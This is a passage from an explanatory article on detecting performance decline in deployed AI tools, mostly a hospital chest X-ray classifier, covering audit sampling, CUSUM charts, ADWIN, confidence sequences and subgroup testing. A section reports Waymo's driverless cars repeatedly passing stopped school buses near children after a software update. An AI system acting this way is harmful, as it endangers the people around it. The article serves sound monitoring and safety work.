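Both columns fit the data exactly, so any method that gives the right answer in one case must give the wrong answer in the other. The calculation for prevalence shift is a simple version of the one in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), which uses pneumonia on chest X-rays as an example. To choose between the columns, the hospital needs outside knowledge, such as whether the city has a pneumonia outbreak. The table leaves out concept drift, under which the number of missed cases could be almost anything.

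Most estimators of this kind assume that the relation between inputs and right answers has not changed, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). But a hospital often wants to find out whether that relation has changed.

### How large the errors are

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on images and text. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and actual accuracy.

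| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Learned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, collected anew | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Animals, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals, unfamiliar kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

The last row covers cases such as a model that learned to recognise dogs from some breeds and is then shown others. The learned threshold is still the best method here, but its average error of 11 points makes it a poor guide to accuracy on a new group of patients. The threshold can also fail outside photographs and text. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) warns that the threshold and average confidence can both be badly biased when conditions change the link between confidence and error.

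Flühmann and colleagues tested the methods on three public collections of chest X-rays, training models on each one and applying them to the others. For accuracy, the average error was 0.7 points on data from the same collection and about 5 points on data from another. Average confidence was much worse for sensitivity and failed badly for positive predictive value. The separate thresholds did best overall. When the researchers artificially varied the prevalence from 5% to 95%, every method performed poorly. In another test, they added white bars, mostly to images showing disease, so that the model learned to rely on the bars. They then removed the link between the bars and disease in the test images. The estimates fell along with the true performance, but by too little. The researchers recommend combining these estimates with tests that detect and identify shifts.

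*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) calibrated confidence separately for each class, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Across 197 shifts in photographs and pictures of skin lesions, this reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 6.6 points to 5.8, in sensitivity from 20 to 15, and in positive predictive value from 31 to 27. Combining several confidence scores improved the estimates further. Still, a method with a typical error of 15 points in sensitivity could not reliably detect the eight-point drop that the gateway fault caused in the X-ray tool.

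### A second opinion on brain bleeds

Disagreement between models can also help assess a tool's answer for an individual patient. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) describe the Ensemble Monitoring Model in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*. It checks a commercial tool that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The monitor runs each scan through five models with different designs, trained separately for the same task, and calculates the percentage that agree with the commercial tool. It needs only the scan and the tool's answer, so it works even if the vendor doesn't disclose how the tool works.

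In *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, Carey reports that the radiologist sees the result as a colour while reading the scan. Green means more confidence than usual in the tool's answer, yellow means about the same, and red means less. A red result is a reason to look more closely or ask a colleague.

The team tested the monitor on nearly 3,000 scans. When the commercial tool reported a bleed, the monitor improved accuracy by up to 39%, while false alarms (a red result when the tool was right) stayed below 1%. This held at prevalences from 5%, typical of outpatients, to 30%, typical of emergencies. The gain depends on radiologists correcting the mistakes the monitor flags.

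The monitor was less useful when the tool reported no bleed. At 5% prevalence, 98% of those answers were correct, so 1,000 of them contained only about 20 mistakes. If the monitor turned red for half of the mistakes and for 5% of the correct answers, it would produce 10 useful alarms and 49 false ones. The balance of useful to false alarms was better at 30% prevalence.

A hospital could also track the monthly share of red results as a sign of drift. Models with different designs probably share fewer errors than two copies of the same model, but they can still make the same mistakes. The five models' mistakes were mostly on scans that radiologists also find difficult. The monitor's performance also varied by sex, age and race. Each new task needs its own labelled training data, although data from 4,592 patients, a quarter of the full training set, was nearly enough for this one.

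### How many scans to re-read

An audit sample avoids the assumptions behind all these estimates. The hospital chooses unflagged scans at random and has a radiologist read them again. The choice is random because picking scans that look interesting would overstate the amount of disease, and picking clear ones would understate it. The radiologist should not know what the tool or the first report concluded, so it helps to mix in some flagged scans.

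If a share p of the unflagged scans show disease, the number of scans needed for a margin of error of d (at 95% confidence) is about

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

For the X-ray tool p is about 0.6%. The last column below assumes that the hospital already knows the 450 correct flags.

| Margin of error | Scans to re-read | Missed cases found, on average | Range for the tool's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
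| 0.3 points | 2,550 | 15 | 85–95% |
| 0.2 points | 5,730 | 34 | 87–93% |
| 0.1 points | 22,900 | 137 | 88–91% |

At a minute per scan, even the smallest of these audits takes a radiologist about 42 hours. The largest needs more unflagged scans than the hospital takes in two months. (The formula is only approximate when the audit finds few cases, and an exact binomial interval is safer.)

Small audits can be falsely reassuring. A sample of 100 unflagged scans has a 55% chance of containing no missed disease. After a clean result, the hospital can say with 95% confidence only that the rate of missed disease among unflagged scans is below about 3%. A rate that high would mean 258 missed patients a month and a sensitivity of 64%. It takes about 500 scans to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case. Repeating the audit every month accumulates evidence, but it requires a statistical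 test designed for repeated checks.

The hospital may want to sample some groups more heavily, and then it has to weight the results. Suppose 600 of the unflagged scans come from portable machines and 8,000 from fixed ones. Radiologists re-read 300 of the portable scans and find 6 missed cases, and re-read 400 of the fixed ones and find 2. Each portable scan in the sample stands for 2 scans and each fixed one for 20, so the estimated total is

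6 · 2 + 2 · 20 = 52 missed cases

Without weights, 8 cases in 700 scans would give an estimated total of 98. The margin of error on the weighted estimate of 52 is about 55 either way. Almost all of that comes from the fixed machines, where one more case would add 20 to the total, so this sample gives a much better estimate for portable scans than for the hospital as a whole. The hospital could also re-read more of the unflagged scans that scored just below the threshold, where missed disease is more likely. It would still need to re-read some with very low scores, because a fault in the images could hide disease there.

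Audit samples would matter even more if radiologists stopped reading unflagged scans. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, discuss letting software report normal X-rays by itself, which British rules currently forbid. They point out that the usual audits compare the software with a radiologist's report, which would no longer exist. They suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the scans the software called normal. The hospital couldn't rely on incident reports instead, because staff report too few incidents with medical devices.

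They cite studies in which such tools reached a sensitivity above 99% while correctly clearing 28% to 67% of healthy scans. With the X-ray tool's patients, a sensitivity of 99% would mean 5 missed cases among roughly 2,700 to 6,400 cleared scans. Radiologists would have to re-read between 1,600 and 3,800 of the cleared scans to have a 95% chance of finding a missed case. Nash and colleagues also want radiologists and trainees to keep seeing normal scans so that they don't lose the skill of recognising them, and some of this re-reading could serve that purpose.

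### When the label is wrong

The reference standard is the method that supplies the labels. The Royal College of Radiologists prefers laboratory results or the patient's final outcome, but accepts a radiologist's report or a later scan. These methods can give different answers. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), two people who looked at a set of 650 chest X-rays found fluid around the lungs in 122 and 114 of them, and settled on 136 after resolving their differences. Two people who worked from the written reports found it in 92 and 93. A tool that correctly flagged all 136 would appear to raise more than 40 false alarms if the hospital judged it by the reports.

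Small errors matter most when disease is rare. Suppose the radiologist who re-reads unflagged scans misses 10% of disease and sees disease in 1% of healthy scans. Among 8,600 scans, that radiologist will report 45 of the 50 real cases and about 86 false ones. The hospital will conclude that the tool missed 131 patients and has a sensitivity of 77%. If the error rates are known, a formula can correct for them:

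true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (reader's sensitivity − false positive rate)

Here the estimate is (1.52% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or about 0.58%, which is correct. But if the hospital thinks the false positive rate is 1.2%, it will get 0.36%, or 31 missed patients. It is safer to have a second expert check the 131 positives, or to confirm them with a CT scan. Either check removes most of the false positives, but neither finds the 5 cases that the first radiologist missed.

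AI models can produce labels much more cheaply. Carey's article notes that hospitals can use a language model to compare a tool's output with the radiologist's finished report, but this has to wait until the report is written. The labels then contain the radiologist's mistakes as well as the language model's. Using another X-ray model to label the images is riskier, because it may resemble the tool and miss the same patients.

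The hospital can combine many cheap labels from an AI model with a few more accurate ones from experts. Suppose the AI model labels all 8,600 unflagged scans and finds disease in 120, or 1.4%. Experts then label a random 1,000 of those scans and find 6 cases where the AI model found 14. The AI model overstated the rate by 0.8 points, so the corrected estimate is 0.6%, or about 52 missed patients. The random sample removes the AI model's bias, and if the AI model and the experts usually agree, the estimate is more precise than one based on the experts' 1,000 labels alone. The correction applies only to the version of the AI model and the kind of scans that the experts checked, so the hospital has to repeat the check whenever either changes.

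## Testing for real decline as outcomes come in

Once labels arrive from radiologists' reports or an audit sample, the hospital can count the X-ray tool's errors instead of estimating them. It still has to decide when a run of bad results is more than chance. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, which applies industrial quality control to medical AI, distinguishes common-cause variation, the ordinary ups and downs of a stable process, from special-cause variation, which has a cause worth investigating; either can lower a month's figures.

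### Repeated checks and false alarms

If the hospital runs a significance test at the 5% level on each week's new cases and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If it instead tests all cases since launch every week, that chance grows more slowly because the tests share data, but a false alarm will still come eventually.

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated random yes-or-no outcomes with a 60% chance of "yes". They calculated an ordinary lower confidence limit for that rate, which should be above the true 60% in 10% of samples, and it was when they checked each sample once. When they recalculated the limit as outcomes came in, up to 1,000, the share of runs in which it had been above 60% at some point quickly passed 10%.

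Dividing the allowed 10% chance of a false alarm among all future checks keeps false alarms under control. In one tested scheme, the first check gets 6.1%, the tenth 0.06%, and later ones even less. But this method treats overlapping tests as if they were unrelated, so it is stricter than necessary and misses real declines.

Two numbers describe how well a monitor handles this problem. The false-alarm interval, which statisticians call the average run length, is the average time or number of cases before an alarm when nothing is wrong. The detection delay is the time or number of cases between the start of a decline and the alarm. The weekly test at the 5% level has a false-alarm interval of 20 weeks. Testing at the 1% level would lengthen the interval to 100 weeks, but a week's results would have to be worse to set off the alarm, so the detection delay would also grow.

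### The cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence case by case, so several slightly bad weeks count together. Hospitals often use it to monitor surgeons, according to *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*. To set one up for the X-ray tool, the hospital picks an acceptable miss rate, here 10% of diseased scans, and an unacceptable one, here 20%. Each diseased scan then changes the sum by the logarithm of how much more probable its result is at the bad rate than at the good one:

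- a miss adds ln(0.20 / 0.10) = 0.693
- a hit adds ln(0.80 / 0.90) = −0.118

If the sum would fall below zero, it stays at zero, so a long good period can't offset later misses and hide a decline. The hospital raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h. Starting from zero, three misses in a row raise the sum to 2.08, and it then takes 18 hits to return it to zero.

At a miss rate of 10%, the steps average −0.0367 per case, and at 20% they average +0.0444. Wald's approximation then gives

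false-alarm interval ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) / 0.0367

detection delay ≈ (h + e⁻ʰ − 1) / 0.0444

With 500 diseased scans a month, this works out as follows:

| Alarm line | False-alarm interval | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 440 cases (0.9 months) | 46 cases (3 days) |
| 5 | 3,900 cases (8 months) | 90 cases (5 days) |
| 7 | 29,700 cases (5 years) | 135 cases (8 days) |

Moving the line from 3 to 5 makes false alarms about nine times rarer and only doubles the delay. The hospital can't shorten the delay on this chart without getting more false alarms. The approximation assumes that the sum lands exactly on the line, when it usually overshoots. Correcting for this lengthens the intervals between false alarms by about 30% and the delays by around five cases.

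The gateway fault in month 10 raised the miss rate to 18%, slightly below the rate the chart is designed to detect. With the line at 5, the chart would have raised an alarm after about 125 diseased scans, or just over a week, whereas it took five months for a complaint to reveal the fault. However, the chart can use a case only once its label arrives. This may add days to the delay for radiologists' reports, and would add a year for the bank in the earlier example.

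Luis and colleagues used charts of this kind to study two commercial chest X-ray tools, and detected drift signals for four findings. They built a separate model for each finding, such as a mass in the middle of the chest, to predict from a patient's age and sex how likely the tool was to report it. They used one chart to detect a doubling of the odds of a positive output and another to detect a halving. To set each alarm line, they simulated 5,000 runs without drift and chose the line that about 5% of them crossed. They didn't correct for the number of charts, and 80 charts with that error rate would produce four false signals on average. They also couldn't chart the tools' outputs at the second site, because the platform had deleted the raw data after 30 days.

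The same study charted how often each of eight readers accepted the tools' results over 180 cases. None of the charts raised an alarm. But a regression on all four readers at one site estimated that agreement rose from roughly 70% to 83% over ten sessions. With 180 cases, a chart for one reader can easily miss a change of that size. The study had no diagnoses for these cases, so the rise could mean that readers had learned when to trust the tool or that they had stopped checking it.

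### A window that adjusts itself

The CUSUM chart needs a good rate and a bad rate in advance. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, needs neither. It keeps a window of recent results and adjusts the window's length:

1. Add the newest result to the window.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, at many different points.
3. For each split, compare the two averages.
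4. If they differ by more than chance would explain, report a change and drop the oldest results. Otherwise let the window grow.

In the version that engineers normally use, the difference has to exceed

ε = √(2σ² · ln(2/δ′) / m) + 2 · ln(2/δ′) / (3m)

where σ² is the variance of the results in the window, and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ for parts with n₀ and n₁ results. The allowed error rate δ is divided by the length of the window to give δ′, because there are so many possible splits.

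Suppose the window holds 2,000 diseased scans with a miss rate of 10%, followed by 500 with a miss rate of 20%. With δ at 5%, ε is 9.7 percentage points, so the ten-point difference is just large enough to detect. ADWIN needs about a month to find this change, which the CUSUM chart would find within a week. It takes longer because it has to allow for a change of any size in either direction and also estimate the starting rate. δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each check, not over the tool's lifetime.

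### Gradual and seasonal change

After ADWIN drops the old results, it uses the worse performance as its reference. This is useful for keeping a model up to date, but if a hospital has several small declines and responds to none of them, its monitor could end up showing the tool as stable.

A sliding reference, such as the previous month, can miss a slow decline. Suppose the X-ray tool's miss rate rises by half a percentage point a month. A comparison of one month with the previous one has a margin of error of about 3.7 points, so the rise is far too small to notice, even though the miss rate doubles in 20 months. With the first three months as a fixed reference, the difference exceeds the margin after about seven months. The CUSUM chart also has a fixed reference, the 10% rate. Its sum starts to climb on average once the miss rate passes 14.5%, which takes nine months here, though chance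 may well trigger the alarm earlier.

A fixed reference doesn't account for seasonal changes in performance. If the tool misses 10% of diseased scans in summer and 12% every winter, a CUSUM chart with its alarm line at 5 will raise an alarm about every two months in winter and every eight months in summer. The hospital can give each season its own expected rate, but this takes several years of data. With only one year of data, nobody can tell a bad winter from a lasting decline.

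Studies of medical care can use longer baselines because the records often go back further. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) charted how many newborns had a low Apgar score, a quick rating of a baby's condition, five minutes after birth. They calculated expected rates from births in 2001 to 2004 and used them to monitor 2005, with separate charts for first-time mothers and women who had given birth before. They designed the charts to detect either a 50% rise or a 50% fall in the odds of a low score.

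Adjusting for the season stops the winter alarms, but the tool still misses more patients in winter. The hospital should therefore also look at the unadjusted miss rate.

### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a sample size that the hospital fixes in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new case, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. The hospital can therefore check the results as often as it likes and stop at any time, but the intervals are wider. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) gives a formula for normally distributed data under which the 95% sequence is about twice as wide as the ordinary interval after 500 cases.

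Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to track a deployed model's risk, meaning its expected loss:

1. From labelled baseline cases, calculate an upper limit U on the original risk.
2. After each new labelled case, calculate a lower limit Lₜ on the average risk since monitoring began.
3. Raise an alarm if Lₜ > U + ε, where ε is now a tolerance that the hospital has chosen.

If the average risk never exceeds the original risk by more than the tolerance, the probability that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most δ, however long it runs. Because δ covers the errors in both limits, the method allows for an imprecise baseline, whereas the CUSUM chart assumes the 10% baseline is exact.

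The guarantee needs few assumptions. The loss must have a fixed minimum and maximum, as it does when each prediction is scored as right or wrong. The baseline cases must be a random sample from normal conditions. Later cases must be independent of one another, but their distribution can change in any way. Daily X-rays of the same intensive care patient break the independence assumption, because the tool may make the same mistake on every scan. The labelled cases must also represent the cases the hospital cares about, so labelling only the flagged scans is not enough.

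Podkopaev and Ramdas ask whether the harm exceeds a tolerance, not whether anything has changed, because many changes are harmless and alarms cost money. (How to set the tolerance depends on what the hospital will do after an alarm.)

In one experiment, researchers trained a network on handwritten digits, then tested it on altered images, tolerating a rise of up to 10 percentage points in the error rate. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently caused an alarm, though a person would probably find this the mildest alteration. In photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest fog was consistently harmful.

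### When the decline comes late

The method has a weakness when a tool works well for a long time before it fails. Suppose the hospital's baseline of 1,500 diseased scans gives an upper limit of 11.5% for the miss rate, and its tolerance is 2 points. The alarm then goes off only when the lower limit for the miss rate during monitoring is above 13.5%. If the miss rate were 20% from the day monitoring began, Shekhar and Ramdas's formula suggests that the alarm would take roughly 650 cases, or between five and six weeks.

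But the gateway fault came after six months of good results, which keep the average miss rate down. The average would take nearly five months to pass 13.5%, and the lower limit would take even longer, by which time the hospital would already have received the complaint.

One remedy is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. Tests that began shortly before the fault contain few good results to dilute it. Shekhar and Ramdas instead build two confidence sequences after each case, one forwards from the first case and one backwards from the latest, and raise an alarm when the two no longer overlap. A monitor that has to react quickly for years will occasionally raise a false alarm, so both remedies give the hospital a weaker guarantee. They ensure a minimum average interval between false alarms rather than a small chance of ever having one. In Shekhar and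 Ramdas's method, an error rate of one in 1,000 for each sequence guarantees an average interval of at least 500 cases.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, monitor the current risk instead of the average since launch. Their method works like a bet. Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the X-ray tool's miss rate is above 10%. With a suitable stake, each miss doubles the money and each hit costs a ninth of it. If the miss rate is 10%, the gambler breaks even on average:

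0.1 · 2 + 0.9 · 8/9 = 1

The chance of ever reaching £10 is therefore at most 10%, so the hospital can raise an alarm at £10. The logarithms of the two factors are 0.693 and −0.118, the same steps as on the CUSUM chart. But the chart resets at zero, while the gambler has to win back the money lost in good months.

Timans and colleagues adjust the stake to recent results, which limits the losses, but their analysis still gives a longer worst-case delay when the change comes later. Setting the stake from only a sliding window of recent cases speeds up detection but raises the risk of a false alarm. They tested the method on a classifier of land use in satellite images, trained on 11 years of images and monitored on the next five. The classifier's error rate fell slightly in the second year of monitoring and then rose sharply. Among the methods that limit false alarms, the betting method had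 the shortest delays. Tracking the average error rate led to some premature alarms.

### Few labels, or none

All these methods need a steady supply of labels. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) try to remove that need in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They train a second model on labelled baseline cases to predict the size of the main model's errors. They then choose a cutoff for the predicted error above which most cases actually have large errors, and use a confidence sequence to track the share of new cases above it. The second model's predictions can be quite inaccurate as long as they separate large errors from small ones.

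To limit false alarms, the method relies on the assumption that cases wrongly placed above the cutoff don't become more common. A new scanner could break this assumption if the second model rates its images as difficult but the X-ray tool reads them correctly. And if the second model doesn't detect a new kind of error, the method may not raise an alarm.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on US census data. For each state, they trained a model on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied the model to the rest of the country from 2014 to 2018. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. They counted any rise in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been trivial. Even so, the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that a model still works.

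A few expert labels help considerably. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines Podkopaev and Ramdas's test with the method described earlier, which uses a few expert labels to correct many labels from an AI model. A poor AI labeller slows detection but doesn't affect the limit on false alarms.

In the researchers' experiments, each time step included one case with a true label and 15 without. They gradually added noise to photographs in the first experiment and gave a small language model harder questions in the second.

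| Time step | Photographs | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk exceeds the tolerance | 600 | 280 |
| Alarm with true and AI labels | about 760 | about 500 |
| Alarm with true labels only | about 800 | about 530 |

A third method, which used no true labels, raised no alarm on the photographs during the experiment. The AI labels shortened the delay by 20% for the photographs and 12% for the language model. The gain was modest, since the method used more than 11,000 AI labels on the photographs to replace about 40 true ones. A better labeller shortened the delay more. The alarm for the language model came at step 450 when GPT-4.1 labelled its answers, compared with step 509 with the weakest labeller. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. A hospital that wanted to limit that chance to 5% would have to wait longer for an alarm.

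The method tracks the average risk since monitoring began, so it also takes longer to detect a decline that starts late. The cases the expert reviews must be a random sample of all new cases, as in an audit.

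## Finding decline in new user groups and rare situations

A CUSUM chart or a confidence sequence on the X-ray tool's overall miss rate can stay below its alarm line while the tool gets much worse for a small group of patients. Portable machines now take 7% of the hospital's scans, or 700 a month. If 5% of those show disease, as in the hospital as a whole, that makes 35 diseased cases. Suppose the tool's sensitivity on portable scans has fallen from 90% to 80%, while it still flags 90% of the other 465 diseased scans. Its overall sensitivity is then

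(465 · 0.90 + 35 · 0.80) / 500 = 89.3%

The tool now misses seven portable cases a month, up from 3.5. The overall figure has dropped by only 0.7 points, and chance alone can move it by nearly three points in an ordinary month.

The number of diseased cases n needed to detect a fall from p₀ to p₁ is about

n = [1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The constant 1.645 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% in a one-sided test, which checks only for a fall. The constant 0.842 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting the fall, at 80%.

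| Figure tracked | Fall | Diseased cases needed | Wait if all have labels | Wait if a tenth have labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable scans | 90% to 80% | 69 | 2 months | 20 months |
| All scans | 90% to 89.3% | 11,600 | nearly 2 years | 19 years |

In the nearly two years before the overall figure revealed the problem, the tool would miss about 80 extra patients.

Even the two-month figure is optimistic, because the formula treats the 90% baseline as exact. At launch, portable machines took only 2% of scans, so the first three months include only about 30 portable scans of patients with the disease. With a baseline that small, the hospital would have only a 41% chance of showing that sensitivity had fallen, even if it knew that sensitivity was now exactly 80%. It could make the baseline more precise by running the archived model on portable scans from before the launch.

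### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Averages hide rare situations in the same way. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly failed to do so.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The software could now classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and an older feature, meant to keep the cars out of the way of buses, then made the car drive on.

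On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus near children who were getting off. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation in October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says earlier incidents were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars* reports that the Atlanta incident also led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its own buses. The district's assistant police chief says in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the bus drivers had not reported any problem.

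The footage showed 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, describes a car that passed a bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during bus hours, and Waymo refused.

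The buses' cameras record every vehicle that passes, whether or not the vehicle's software treated passing as a mistake. A monitor that counted only collisions would have missed the violations, because no collisions occurred. The most useful figure would be the share of encounters with stopped buses that ended in a violation, but neither Waymo's report nor the district's letter includes it.

According to Waymo's own report, written for the regulator afterwards, the company's monitoring identified the first known event, also on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Waymo paid each of the district's tickets on time, so it knew about those incidents, yet it at first rejected the district's view that the cars endangered students. The outside cameras gave the district an independent count it could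 use to challenge the company.

Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. On 5 November it assured the district that the updates were in place. The district counted five violations after that, but some of those cars may still have had the old software. The old software cannot explain the incidents in January. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's total reached 24 by mid-January. The district had issued 25 tickets by March.

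At least one of the January incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US transport accident investigators, describes a car that stopped correctly on 12 January and prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Testing the driving software alone would not have revealed this problem, because the remote assistants are also part of the deployed system.

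In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The inquiry will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Austin had already counted 19 of its 25 incidents by 20 November 2025, so NHTSA is probably including incidents from elsewhere. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but part of that period was summer holiday, and a citation requires someone to record the violation.

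### Cohorts named in advance

A hospital can look for hidden declines by listing patient groups before it sees any results and tracking the tool's performance on each. Good candidates are groups that were scarce in the training data or whose scans differ in some obvious way, such as patients who have portable scans, which staff often take with the patient lying down. The list should also include groups for whom a missed diagnosis would be especially harmful, even if there is no reason to expect the tool to fail on them.

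The hospital should make its list of groups to test before it looks at the results. If it instead picks out the group that did worst and tests that one, it will often find a "significant" decline that was only bad luck. *meval* (2025), which describes a statistical toolbox for this kind of analysis, compares the practice to inventing a hypothesis after seeing the data.

A problem may affect only people who share two features. Suppose 10 of the 35 diseased portable cases a month are patients over 80, and the tool flags only 6 of them. It flags 22 of the other 25, so its sensitivity is 80% for all portable scans but 60% for portable scans of patients over 80. A hospital that looked only at age could miss this. If another 90 diseased patients over 80 were scanned on fixed machines and the tool flagged 81 of them, its sensitivity for the whole age group would be 87%.

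Such intersections soon become too small to measure. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a method for auditing the fairness of clinical risk models, analysed 78 patient groups. The median group had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. In simulations, even 8,000 patients per group gave only a 73% chance of detecting a five-point gap in error rates, partly because only patients who have the disease count towards sensitivity.

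### Testing many groups at once

Three scanner types, four age bands, two sexes and five clinics make 120 combinations, each averaging about four diseased scans a month. If the hospital tests all 120 at the 5% level when nothing has changed, it should expect about six false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.04% for each test. The hospital would then need about 179 diseased cases to detect the fall on portable scans, and detection would take five months instead of two. With a list of only ten cohorts, it would need 123 cases, or three and a half months. Adding a cohort therefore makes it harder to detect a decline in each of the others.

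Other corrections are less strict. The Holm correction, which *meval* uses, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten cohorts, it compares the smallest with 5%/10, the next with 5%/9 and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure compares the p-value at rank i with i · 5%/10, finds the last one that is below its line, and accepts that one and all those before it. Here are the five smallest p-values from an imaginary set of ten:

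| Rank | p-value | Holm line | Benjamini-Hochberg line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 0.56% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 0.63% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.71% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 0.83% | 2.5% |

Without a correction, the hospital would investigate five cohorts. Bonferroni and Holm each leave one, and Benjamini-Hochberg leaves four. Bonferroni and Holm keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, while Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cohorts below 5%. Benjamini-Hochberg is looser, which makes sense if an alarm only leads a radiologist to re-read some scans. None of these corrections accounts for repeating the tests every month. To account for that, the hospital could run a separate confidence sequence for each cohort and divide the allowed error rate among them.

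Performance can also change over time in one patient group and not in others, as it did for patients with respiratory disease in the Toronto study. *"Who experiences large model decay and why?"* (2025) points out that monitors such as Podkopaev and Ramdas's look for harm to overall performance. It proposes a two-stage test that compares two periods. The first stage checks whether performance has declined unacceptably in any subgroup, either because its mix of cases changed or because the relation between inputs and outcomes did. If so, the second stage searches for the variables whose changes explain the decline. A hospital can use this to decide whether to look for a change in its patients or, say, in how a clinic records a laboratory result.

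### Searching for failing groups automatically

The hospital can list only the groups it has thought of and has data on. Slice discovery is an automatic search for groups, or slices, on which a model does badly. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, applied it to a model that looks for enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. They used a simplified version of the method from *Domino* (2022):

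1. A general image model, trained on ordinary pictures, turns each X-ray into a list of numbers, which software then shortens.
2. The software adds the tested model's own prediction for that X-ray.
3. It sorts the X-rays into groups with similar images and similar predictions.
4. It assigns new X-rays to these groups.
5. Researchers measure the model's performance in each group and check which recorded features, such as age or the angle of the image, are unusually common there.

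In step 3, the software looks for the groups that make this total as large as possible:

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here zᵢ is the list of numbers for X-ray i, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction, and Sⱼ is group j. A larger γ gives the predictions more influence on the grouping. The original method also used the correct labels, but this version does not, so a hospital could group new scans before their diagnoses arrive. It would still need those diagnoses for step 5.

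The researchers tested the model on 22,281 X-rays, which the method sorted into 15 groups. Across these groups, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% and sensitivity from 10% to 98%. Across groups based on recorded features such as sex, age and race, accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% and sensitivity from 39% to 60%.

The method produces these wider ranges partly because it groups X-rays by the model's own predictions. The worst group consisted almost entirely of X-rays that the model had classified as positive, so its sensitivity was high (98%) and its specificity low (2%). A group of mostly negative predictions will likewise have a low sensitivity. The AUROC is less affected by this grouping, and it differed significantly from the rest only in the worst group. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much the search found that ordinary features had missed.

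Some of the groups could still be useful. By looking at the images, the researchers noticed that one group contained many patients with pacemakers. In another, made up largely of men with a high body mass index, the model found only 10% of enlarged hearts. A hospital could send such patients' scans straight to a radiologist. Other groups had no explanation in the recorded data. The groups are also not fixed categories, since a different image model produced different ones.

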